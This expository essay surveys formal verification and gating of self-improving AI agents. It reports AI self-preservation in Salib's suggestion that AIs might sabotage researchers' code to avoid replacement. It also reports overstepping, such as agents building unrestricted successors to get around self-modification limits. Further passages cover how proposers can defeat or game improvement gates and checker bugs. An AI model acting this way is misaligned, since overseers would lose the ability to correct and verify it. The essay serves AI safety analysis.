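The lift engineers' proof covers only what the sensor reports. To prove that the lift never moves with its doors actually open, they would also need a mathematical description of how the sensor behaves, including how often it fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalises this into a scheme with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The AI itself may remain a black box, and the scheme does not depend on how it was produced, so a rewritten agent would just need a new certificate.

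The authors rank possible verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Only levels 8 to 10 give the strong guarantees they want. Most testing, including automated attempts to make a system fail, ranks lower.

Dalrymple and colleagues' own simplest example shows how much depends on the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Small errors in the model therefore add up just as small risks per rewrite do, even if the proof is flawless. They suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a safe mode unless the AI passes verification again at the end.

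The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. Dalrymple cancelled a planned phase of machine learning research because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway (ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). After becoming programme director, Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). It moves the £18 million for that phase to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, which are now meant to cover a wider range of systems than first planned. She also thinks the world is now less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The programme ends in 2027, and its first focus is cybersecurity, so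 the tools will first be used to build more secure software rather than to control a frontier model.

### Can anyone specify the real world?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He added that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about an AI acting in the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one proposal about biological harm would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomed verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann called these the two most substantive critiques she knew of.

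Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, which theirs at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI could be dangerous only if it could plan reliably, and that if reliable planning is possible, so is a sufficiently accurate world model. But an AI could have an accurate model that nobody can read or check. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest allowing for a range of things people might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case, which keeps the model readable but makes the proof harder to find.

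Even with a perfect world model, somebody has to define what counts as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and some cases are disputed. Designers can use a measurable substitute for harm, but an AI that optimises hard may find harmful actions that score well on it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is valuable long before anyone can formalise "Don't harm humans", because rules such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials" are easy to write down. This is a good reason to verify login software, but it is much less help to someone who wants a general-purpose agent to keep its goal through a thousand rewrites.

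### What cheap proofs change

When Muehlhauser reviewed formal verification in 2013, its cost was one of the strongest arguments against relying on it. AI has since greatly reduced that cost. The makers of Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, reported (Lean (2026)) that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved it correct without human help. AI can also write proofs far too long for people to write. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). People won't read all of that, but Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme doesn't require them to. Schmidhuber's problem of finding proofs is therefore less serious than it was, at least for statements that people already know how to formalise.

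A limited form of self-rewriting agent with an outside checker also exists now. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools and methods for finding proofs. A trusted copy of Lean decides whether each proof is valid, so the agent cannot exaggerate its success. But Lean does not check the rewrites, so a new version needs no proof that it is better or safer than the last.

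As proofs grow too long to read, errors in the checker matter more. The same post by Trail of Bits, a security company, demonstrated a bug that made Lean display a very short bogus proof of Fermat's theorem as correct. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. This bug let a malicious program running alongside Lean's core checker get any statement accepted, including false ones. It did not affect the procedure the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, and people can also run the same proof through several independently written checkers. These precautions would be essential with an agent that has something to gain from a false proof.

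Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement it is given. The main theorem about a verified version of zlib is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, but a program that simply copied its input would also satisfy that theorem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes testing this version on unusual inputs. In 105 million runs, the blogger found no memory errors in the verified code. The tests did find two bugs outside the proofs, one in a part that had no specification and the other in the underlying Lean software, which the proofs had assumed to be correct.

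Ammann likewise concludes in her thesis that as verification scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". AI can help people write specifications by suggesting drafts and finding cases where two drafts disagree, but people still have to judge which draft matches what they want, and a proof cannot settle that. If they discover a mistake in the specification after the agent has rewritten itself many times, they will need a way to change it that the agent cannot use for its own ends. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest building rules for such changes, such as requiring a vote, into secure hardware, but those rules would also need a correct specification.

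## The view that no automatic check can vet every rewrite

A check that demands proof rejects many good rewrites along with the bad ones. Sceptics argue that no automatic check could judge every rewrite correctly, however fast the computer and however clearly people have specified what they want. Mathematical theorems support this view, though some sceptics conclude more than the theorems justify.

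### Rice's theorem

The basic result, from Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), is about properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

No automatic checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever start the lift's motor while the sensor reports open doors. Suppose one could. Take any program A, such as one that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture, and write a lift program that runs A in isolation and, if A finishes, starts the motor with the doors open. This lift program breaks the rule if and only if A finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

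The theorem applies to designed agents too, because the checker in this argument can already read every line of the code. But questions about the code itself are often easy to answer. A short program can check whether a door test comes before every motor command, and that may be enough to guarantee the behaviour.

### A candidate that consults the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and four colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, applies this reasoning to agents that rewrite themselves. The current agent is a program p, and a proposed rewrite is another program q. Each has a true score J, which measures how good it really is by whatever standard people care about, even if no computer can calculate it. The gate V is a program that reads p and q and always finishes with 1 (accept) or 0 (refuse). Two properties are desirable:

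- Soundness: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate accepts no bad rewrite.
- Completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate refuses no good one.

The paper's first theorem states that no gate is both sound and complete, though a gate can easily be sound by refusing every rewrite or complete by accepting every rewrite.

The proof uses a very simple score. An agent scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let the current agent p output 0, so that J(p) = 0. The candidate q contains a copy of the gate and runs it on p and q. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. If the gate refuses q, then q outputs 1. (Programmers can write a program that refers to its own complete code in this way, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene.)

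If the gate accepts q, q scores 0, no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement and is not complete. This holds however the gate reaches its decision, so a cleverer gate would also fail, but on a different q.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour and ranks at least one program above another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single gate, this nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their version adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. The candidate is an extreme case of a practical problem, which is that a system able to predict what its reviewer will approve can write proposals to suit the reviewer instead of making real improvements.

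### Searching, randomness and secrecy

Moser and colleagues prove that no program can always pick an improvement from a generator's list of candidates whenever the list contains one, even if it can read the generator's code. This rules out a search program that only has to find one improvement, rather than judge every candidate. Their generator puts one special candidate at the top of the list and fills the rest with copies of p. The special candidate runs the search program and outputs 0 if the search picks it, and 1 if not. If the search picks the special candidate, that candidate is no improvement, and if the search doesn't pick it, the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

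A gate that tosses coins faces the same limit. Suppose it always finishes and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every pair of programs. An ordinary program could then work through every possible sequence of coin tosses and choose the more probable answer. That program would always be right, which the first theorem rules out.

Keeping the gate's code secret can stop a particular proposer, which needs the code to write the candidate that defeats the gate. But that candidate exists whether or not anybody can write it, so the gate is still not both sound and complete. Secrecy also becomes less effective as the proposer learns from each acceptance and refusal. If the gate is the agent's own reasoning, as in much of MIRI's work, secrecy is impossible because the agent proposing the rewrite already has the gate's code.

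### What time limits restore

The guarantees hold again if the gate checks only what each program does within a fixed number of steps, T, considers a fixed number of proposals, and limits how long it waits for each one. It can then run every proposal for T steps and choose the first that scores higher than the current agent. This procedure always finishes and computes the time-limited score correctly.

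The candidate that consults the gate is no longer a problem. The gate has to run several programs for up to T steps each, so it takes more than T steps in total. A candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself therefore cannot answer within T steps, and scores 0. The step limit can differ between agents, as long as the gate can calculate it in advance.

Real gates have time limits, so this is the more practical case. But the guarantee now covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues show how badly that can go wrong over several rewrites. In the 10-task version of their example, the true score counts the tasks an agent eventually gets right, and the measured score counts those it gets right within T steps. The first agent gets all ten right but takes more than T steps on each. Each rewrite makes the agent fast at one task and wrong at another.

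| Rewrites accepted | Right in time (measured score) | Right but late | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Over five rewrites, the measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. The gate assesses the measured score correctly every time, and none of the candidates contains code to consult or deceive it. The programs are artificial, since they just idle before giving their late answers, but the same thing can happen whenever a test leaves out something people care about.

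Moser and colleagues suggest testing the agent again from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They don't settle how fast the drift could grow if the proposer adapts to the test schedule. The example also shows a risk in Yudkowsky's plan to put every rewrite through the same check. If the check can't detect some kind of damage, every rewrite can cause it.

### What a gate that demands proof must miss

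A check like the Gödel machine's is sound as long as its axioms prove only truths, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements.

A computer could list everything such a gate would accept by generating all possible proofs in turn and noting which ones prove an improvement. But no computer can list all the real improvements. Under the simple score, a program that outputs 1 is an improvement on p exactly if p never outputs 1. A full list of improvements would therefore yield a full list of the programs that never output 1, and Turing's result implies that no computer can produce that list. So the gate must miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, its designers could add them by hand to complete the list. Adding more axioms doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the stronger gate.

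How much this matters depends on the score. Under the simple score, the gate misses improvements only when the current agent runs forever and nobody can prove that it does. If the current agent is known to output 0, anyone can prove that a better program is better by running it until it outputs 1. The loss is more serious if the aim is a lift program that never starts the motor with the doors open. Infinitely many programs meet this aim but can't be proved to, and the gate will reject them even as replacements for a program that is known to be dangerous. Designers who care more about safety than about fast improvement may accept this loss, because a gate can be safe even if it rejects some good programs.

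### Who checks the checker?

Another sceptical argument would apply even if every program were small and finished quickly. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) that people who trust a proof are also trusting whatever checked it. The checker might contain an error, so something else has to check the checker, and so on. The chain typically ends with a person, whose own reasoning nobody can verify. Having a checker verify itself doesn't solve the problem, because an error could make it wrongly confirm its own correctness. More checking can bring people closer to certainty but can't make them certain.

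Yampolskiy cites estimates that software contains between 2.3 and 50 errors per thousand lines. At those rates, even the 300-line Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention would have between about 1 and 15 errors when first written. But people can examine such a short program far more closely than most software and compare its results with those of other checkers. Yampolskiy expects probabilistic methods to provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". His argument therefore rules out certainty, which MIRI had not promised. He quotes a 2013 warning by MIRI's Muehlhauser that terms like "provable safety" do not mean a 100 per cent guarantee.

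Yampolskiy also suggests that capability and control trade off against each other, like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, so that more intelligent agents are harder to predict, control or verify. He offers this as an analogy, without proof. He also treats prediction and verification alike, though it is sometimes possible to verify a property of an agent without being able to predict its actions. Programmers can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves, even if it plays far better than they do and they cannot predict its moves. The Vingean principle relies on this difference.

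Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the regress to AI supervisors. A supervisor able to fully audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would need its own supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to show that, for certain rewriting procedures, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The paper concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

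That conclusion doesn't follow, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The property in question is finishing on every input, and the rewriting procedure turns each program into one that can finish only on the input 0. Every program that has the property therefore loses it, so anyone who knows that the current version has it can be certain that the next one won't. The theorem also covers only procedures that destroy the property in at least one case. A lift that puts every new routine behind the same door test can keep changing its behaviour without losing the guarantee about its doors.

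### Rules that an agent can rewrite

The door test protects passengers only as long as the rewrites leave it in place. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, ask whether an agent's own code can ever guarantee that they will. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. They conjecture that self-improvement has a similar "introspection threshold". To keep improving without outside help, a program would need a complete description of itself and the ability to simulate itself, evaluate the result and change its code.

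Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have crossed this threshold. An agent built on such a model may be able to rewrite its scaffold, but it has only partial knowledge of the underlying network. Their further suggestion that fears of runaway self-improvement may be overstated if the threshold can't be crossed is speculative. They point out that many self-improvement loops soon stop making progress, but several of the studies they cite tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the loops may have stalled for other reasons.

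Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program above the threshold can in principle turn into any other program, and that any part of its code can change, including the part that evaluates rewrites. Yet by Rice's theorem, the program has no general way to tell which rewrites are improvements. They conclude that a safety rule inside the code can never be made permanent. Something the program cannot write to, such as separate hardware or a human institution, has to enforce the rule.

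The proof allows the program to use an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows what such a program could become. It does not show that an agent whose evaluator requires keeping the rule would ever drop it. An outside gate is still a sensible precaution, because the agent's evaluator may contain a mistake.

### Do designers need to judge every program?

The usual reply to all these theorems is that designers don't start with an arbitrary program and ask whether it is safe. Commenters on the LessWrong post *design implement and verify* argue that someone building a calculator needs to find only one program that adds, not sort all possible programs by whether they add. Programmers develop software together with an understanding of why it works. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argues that a superintelligence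 wouldn't choose arbitrary programs either, because it would pick ones that help it solve its problems and are likely to finish. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, likewise argues that Rice's theorem does not in general settle which traits of intelligent machines people can decide.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop this reply into a method in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs always meet a given standard. But designers could start from a few components that provably meet the standard and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many aligned AIs, and an agent could restrict its rewrites to them.

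In their main example, a second program, the judge, examines every output of a neural network. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a default answer that the judge is known to approve. The system's final output therefore always passes the judge, whatever the network has learned, as long as both programs always finish. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge would be easy to write for the lift's doors but very hard to write for harmful advice. The agent must also keep the judge in place when it rewrites itself.

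Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite programs that always finish only allows checking one fixed system at a time. Checking a property across all finite systems is still undecidable, and even a single check can take impossibly long. But Melo and colleagues don't need to check all finite systems if every step of construction preserves the property. It is more important whether any of the programs people can verify are capable enough. Steinhardt proposed a similar restriction in 2013, and Fallenstein doubted that it would work for successors much smarter than their designers. An agent that keeps to verifiable designs may also fall behind one that doesn't.

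Moser and colleagues stress that their results describe the worst case and do not rule out useful gates for restricted settings. Few ordinary programs contain a copy of the gate that will check them. This rarity is only partly reassuring, because an agent that benefits from passing the gate does not choose its proposals at random, and some self-rewriting programs have found ways around their tests.

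The theorems also don't cover a gate that consults a person, since they apply only to procedures that a computer can carry out alone. Moser and colleagues call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole". It doesn't mean that people judge programs better, and no known method lets a person tell whether an arbitrary program will finish. But reviewers can refuse a rewrite they don't understand and ask for a clearer one, and they may notice harm that the measured score leaves out if they can read the rewrite. A reviewer faced with 100,000 unlabelled table entries can do little more than look at the score.

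## The view that the problem can be avoided or left for later

Some researchers doubt that people need to settle in advance how an agent should judge its own rewrites. Paul Christiano thinks a capable agent could work this out for itself, while the legal scholar Peter Salib expects such an agent to refuse most rewrites. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI can improve rapidly without any agent rewriting itself. Designers could also forbid self-improvement, or put the goal where the agent can't edit it.

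### Leaving the judgement to the agent

Christiano helped refine MIRI's work at the November 2012 workshop, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. But in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a post on Arbital, he argues that other parts of AI safety deserve the effort more.

Christiano starts with an agent, A, that shares our values and can estimate any quantity as well as we can. When A considers building an agent B, which may be a new design or a later version of A, it can estimate how well things would go if B existed. If A does this as well as people do, it won't predictably rate B too high or too low, so it will weigh B correctly against the alternatives. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they could hand it to such an AI once they have one.

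The argument assumes that A is already aligned, which is most of what people worry about. Christiano claims only that self-improvement adds little to the difficulty, so the argument isn't circular. But the assumption limits what people can leave to A. If A's values differ slightly from ours, A will judge B by the wrong standard and may carefully preserve the error through every later version.

His other assumption is also doubtful, because an estimate can be unbiased and still far off, and people are not good at judging minds much cleverer than their own. Christiano replies that a well-calibrated agent would know how unsure it was and act with suitable caution. He concedes that this could put the agent at a disadvantage, since less careful competitors would get ahead. But A could do the work on reliability itself, so the question is how much an early start would help, and his intuition is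 that it is "not too valuable". At MIRI's October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky had similarly expected better tools to help, but neither had a way to measure the value of starting early.

Christiano also calls it misleading to talk of "billions" of changes, as Fallenstein had. Ten improvements of 30 per cent multiply an agent's efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14, and by then the original design is obsolete. The agent could save up small changes until together they made a 30 per cent improvement. While it waited, it would still work at no less than about 77 per cent of the speed it could have had. With so few rewrites, the small risk in each would add up to much less than in Fallenstein's calculation.

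A batch of a million small edits is harder to check than a single edit, so the risk per rewrite would probably be higher. Christiano answers that ordinary software releases also combine many small features, whose failures are highly correlated. He adds that most bugs would not matter much. The dangerous kind leaves a program behaving almost exactly as intended but changes its goals, which gives it a reason to hide the change. He thinks programmers can avoid this specific bug more easily than bugs in general. The old version could also monitor the new one as it runs, and might detect the calculation that any decision to deceive has to come from. This is plausible if the monitor can read the calculation, as it might in a designed agent. In a large trained network, doing so depends on tools that researchers are still developing.

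Christiano's post also discusses whether a mistake about logic could become permanent. If designers leave out some valid way of reasoning, the first AI may regard it as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano expects any effective reasoner to adopt whatever methods lead to correct predictions. He points out that people trust themselves because of experience, not because of an axiom, and he would have an agent treat its own judgements like those of wise colleagues, as evidence that new facts can overturn. Experience could correct an agent's logic in this way, but it would help less with the agent's values if Yudkowsky was right that no prediction fails when values drift.

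### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Christiano's agent approves a successor when it expects the successor to share its goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs would have good reason to expect that a successor would not share theirs. The usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are that its goals may differ from theirs, that it will want resources whatever its goals are, and that nobody knows how to align it. The same reasons apply to an AI that is considering building a more capable one.

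Suppose an AI gets credit for every paper clip it makes. If it copies this goal into a more capable successor, the successor will want credit for its own paper clips, and the two will compete for metal. The AI could avoid this by having both work towards a single shared score, or by retraining itself so that there is never a second agent. But training may have taught it to value bending metal, which always earned reward, rather than the score itself. A successor trained on the same score might discover casting and come to value that instead. The first AI would then see the successor as a failure, even though it made more paper clips.

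Small examples of this already exist. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in an environment with fewer keys than chests. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. To pass on its real goal, an AI like this would have to find it in its own weights, which people can't do either.

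Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version with itself.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
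| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely because each ability seems to require the one before. An AI can't deliberately improve itself without understanding that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently, which is nearly enough to see the risk. Building an aligned AI requires building a capable one, and few capable AIs would be aligned. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than improvement, people would probably solve it soon, so he considers that case fairly safe too.

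Salib's ratings are not entirely consistent. In both the fourth and fifth orders, the AI can see the risk and align a successor by the time it learns to improve itself, so it should behave the same way in both. Yet Salib rates one low and the other high.

A larger difficulty is that some improvements are unlikely to change the AI's goal. Commenters on a shorter version of the paper suggested faster processors, better knowledge of the world, and copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib agreed that some changes are safer, but thought they were less likely to transform what an AI can do. One commenter expected such changes to take an AI well above human level anyway. Another asked why the AI couldn't keep backups and undo a bad change. Salib answered that a successor with a different goal would not want to go back.

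An AI might also take the risk knowingly. In reply to the online question *If alignment problem was unsolvable would that avoid doom*, one writer notes that a self-improving AI may not care whether the result shares its former goals. Even one that does care may gamble if waiting is dangerous. Salib observes that people tend to switch off obsolete models, and suggests that AIs might therefore sabotage research into better ones, for instance by adding bugs to the researchers' code. But an AI that expects people to replace it soon could just as well prefer a successor with roughly its own goal to one whose goal it had no part in choosing. An AI that secretly sabotages research would also be worrying in itself, even if the sabotage slowed the research down.

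In Salib's argument, an AI has reason to fear rewriting itself because it can't read its own goal. A designed agent can read its goal and copy it exactly. If the goal is about paper clips in general, not just the ones the agent makes, the copy won't be a competitor. So the transparency that MIRI wanted for safety would also remove one of the agent's reasons not to rewrite itself.

### Improvement without a self-improving agent

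Salib excludes narrow AI tools that people use to improve other AIs, though he calls them a serious danger. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects most improvement to come from AI that does particular jobs for people. AI research and development consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them needs an AI that can do everything. As AI takes over more of these tasks, better tools produce still better tools, and the process could become extremely fast. It might produce a self-transforming agent, but it doesn't need one.

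Drexler sees several advantages in this. A translation program can have vast knowledge without being able to build AI. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software that developers test at length before anyone uses it. If developers can get any service they want this way, they have little reason to build an unstable agent that would be harder to make.

He calls research and development "a transparent process" in the sense that people can know how they developed each component, how much computing power it has, what it can communicate with and whether it can change. The components themselves may be opaque neural networks. The lift's engineers might not understand a network that predicts where passengers will be waiting, but they could still see that it sends its predictions only to the scheduling program and has no connection to the motor.

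It is less certain that people will keep looking. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and an engineer who receives thousands of lines a day can't study them as closely as lines written by hand. Testing can replace some of this reading, but then people know only that the code passed the tests. Drexler expects application development to need a great deal of human guidance, because developers have to find out what users want. He thinks basic research, which sets the overall pace, could be "safe and effective with relatively little human guidance", with people monitoring it from outside the main loop. The algorithms behind every later system would then get the least guidance. If a new training method tended to produce programs that hide their mistakes, all the applications built with it could inherit the fault, and their developers would have to discover it from the outside.

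It is also unclear how much self-modification Drexler's scheme avoids. An AI that writes the training code for the next model is helping to build a successor, whether or not anyone regards the two as one agent. Drexler rightly says that drawing a boundary around a system doesn't simplify its contents, but the same is true of removing one. His scheme does let people decide whether to release each new version, which is a real advantage as long as they understand the versions well enough to know when to refuse.

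In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, describe self-improvement as "fraught with danger" and say it may be slow to achieve. They want to keep people more closely involved by building AI specifically to do research with them, from the first ideas to the experiments, so that both become more capable. Drexler mostly predicts that self-transforming agents will be unnecessary, whereas Weston and Foerster are recommending a course of action that will be harder to keep to if people become the slowest part of the team.

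### An agent that does not improve itself

Designers could also deliberately leave out self-improvement. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that doesn't modify itself extensively. Its capability might come from a very large computer cluster instead. In the article's example, it works on protein folding and nanotechnology while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve.

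If the code never changes, a proof about the code remains valid. But an agent made of known algorithms isn't necessarily transparent, since the algorithms the article describes are "akin to deep learning". The agent may also change a great deal without editing its program. Suppose it keeps a database of useful ways to reason and follows whatever the database recommends. New entries could alter its decisions as much as new code would, so the designers have to decide which data the ban on self-modification covers.

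The ban has drawbacks too. The agent can report a bug in itself but can't repair it, and it gives up the gains from rewriting. By Christiano's arithmetic, a rival that makes ten improvements of 30 per cent each will be nearly 14 times as efficient as an agent that makes none. People could make the same improvements by hand, but this will take longer if the AI is the better programmer. The designers might keep their guarantee but lose any influence over what happens. A ban is therefore most promising when the job is limited enough for the agent to finish before others overtake it, or when competitors accept the same ban.

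Blocking self-improvement while leaving everything else unchanged is also not enough. Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* says that advanced AIs would by default look for ways to defeat a simple block, because greater ability is useful for so many goals. The designers would have to anticipate every workaround the AI might find. The article therefore argues for removing the AI's incentive to improve itself, but leaves open how to do so.

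### Why not hard-wire the goal?

A less drastic restriction would let the agent rewrite most of its code but not its goal. Designers might store the goal in a module the agent can't edit, or hold the agent to stricter rules for editing itself than for other actions. People often propose this as a simple answer to the whole problem, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue in *Tiling Agents* that neither restriction protects what the designers care about.

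Rules about how an agent edits its own code do not stop it from writing a separate program without those rules and running it on another computer. The agent could also have its own code changed from outside, for example by building a robot that opens the case and replaces the memory chip. It could do either without resenting the restriction. If it normally chooses whatever action serves its goal best, and a separate agent would serve the goal better, then building one is a good action by that standard. Yudkowsky made the same point about the shutdown button at the October 2013 meeting.

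Fixing the goal module in place doesn't help if the code around it can change. Suppose the lift's engineers burn its goal into a chip that nothing can alter. The chip receives a list of waiting times and returns their average, which the rest of the program tries to minimize. If the program then rewrites the routine that compiles the list so that it includes only passengers on the ground floor, the chip is unchanged, but the program no longer tries to reduce waiting times for anyone upstairs. What an agent pursues depends on how its other code supplies the module's inputs and uses its output, so keeping the module fixed doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep pursuing the same goal.

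Yudkowsky and Herreshoff derive their naturalistic principle from these cases. An agent that judges changes to itself by the same rule as any other action has nothing to gain by making those changes from outside. The principle also means designers don't have to define where the agent ends. If they used two sets of rules and the agent plugged in a second processor, they would have to say when the processor became part of the agent.

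The reply shows that these restrictions aren't sufficient, but they are still useful. A read-only chip prevents accidental damage to the goal. An outside gate can also control more than self-editing, such as every program the agent sends to another computer. But such a gate has to allow or block actions based on their effects in the world, which is much harder than preventing changes to one file.

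The naturalistic principle rules out an easy way around the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of trusting a successor that reasons as strongly as oneself. Without the principle, an agent could follow one rule for outside actions and another for changing itself. It would take an outside action only after proving that the action achieves the goal. It would change itself only after proving that the new version will act solely on proofs that its own actions pass these same two tests. It would never have to show that whatever the new version proves is true. But building a separate agent is an outside action, so the builder has to prove that the other agent will actually achieve the goal, not just that it will have proofs of doing so. Under the naturalistic principle, every rewrite has to meet that harder standard.

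## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as strongly as it does?

An agent that judges rewrites by the same rule as its other actions has to prove that its successor will achieve the goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in their 2013 tiling paper that this is hard, because an agent that reasons by proof seems able to trust only successors that use weaker mathematics than its own. They named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It arises even if the successor is harmless, has the same goal and runs code that the agent can read in full.

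### From "proved" to "true"

In the register example, an agent earns $20 for writing two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, and loses $1,000 for writing any other pair. Let A1 be the first agent, A0 the successor it wants to build, and C(a, b) the statement "a + b = 8 and a × b = 12".

A0 searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic. If it finds a proof of C(a, b) for some pair, it writes that pair into the registers, and otherwise it leaves them alone. A1 also reasons in Peano arithmetic, and it will hand over the registers only after proving that A0 will never write a wrong pair. A1 doesn't know that A0 will write 2 and 6, so it has to argue about any pair that A0 might write:

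1. If A0 writes a and b, then A0 has found a proof of C(a, b).
2. If A0 has found such a proof, then one exists, so □C(a, b).
3. If □C(a, b), then C(a, b).
4. Therefore, if A0 writes a and b, the pair is correct.

A1 can prove step 1 by reading A0's code, and step 2 is immediate. Step 4 follows from the other three. But step 3 belongs to the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic, and A1 cannot prove it for every pair.

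A1 can prove C(2, 6) by simple arithmetic, so it can also prove that C(2, 6) is true if A0 proves it. The problem is the wrong pairs, such as 3 and 5. A1 can easily prove that C(3, 5) is false, because 3 × 5 is 15. For this pair, step 3 therefore amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic does not prove C(3, 5). If Peano arithmetic proved both C(3, 5) and its negation, it would be inconsistent, so A1 would have to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent to establish this claim. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A1 therefore cannot exclude the possibility that A0 will find a "proof" that 3 × 5 = 12, write 3 and 5, and lose $1,000.

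Anyone who believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent knows this won't happen. If A1 built A0, A0 would write 2 and 6 and collect the $20, but A1 declines to build A0.

This particular puzzle has an easy solution. A0 could add and multiply the two numbers to check them before writing them, and A1 could prove that a program with this test writes only correct pairs. This works because a short calculation can show whether a pair is correct. No such calculation can show that a lift, however long it runs, will keep its motor off whenever the doors are open. For goals like that, a successor may have to rely on a general proof, and its builder then needs something like step 3.

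### The proof of Löb's theorem

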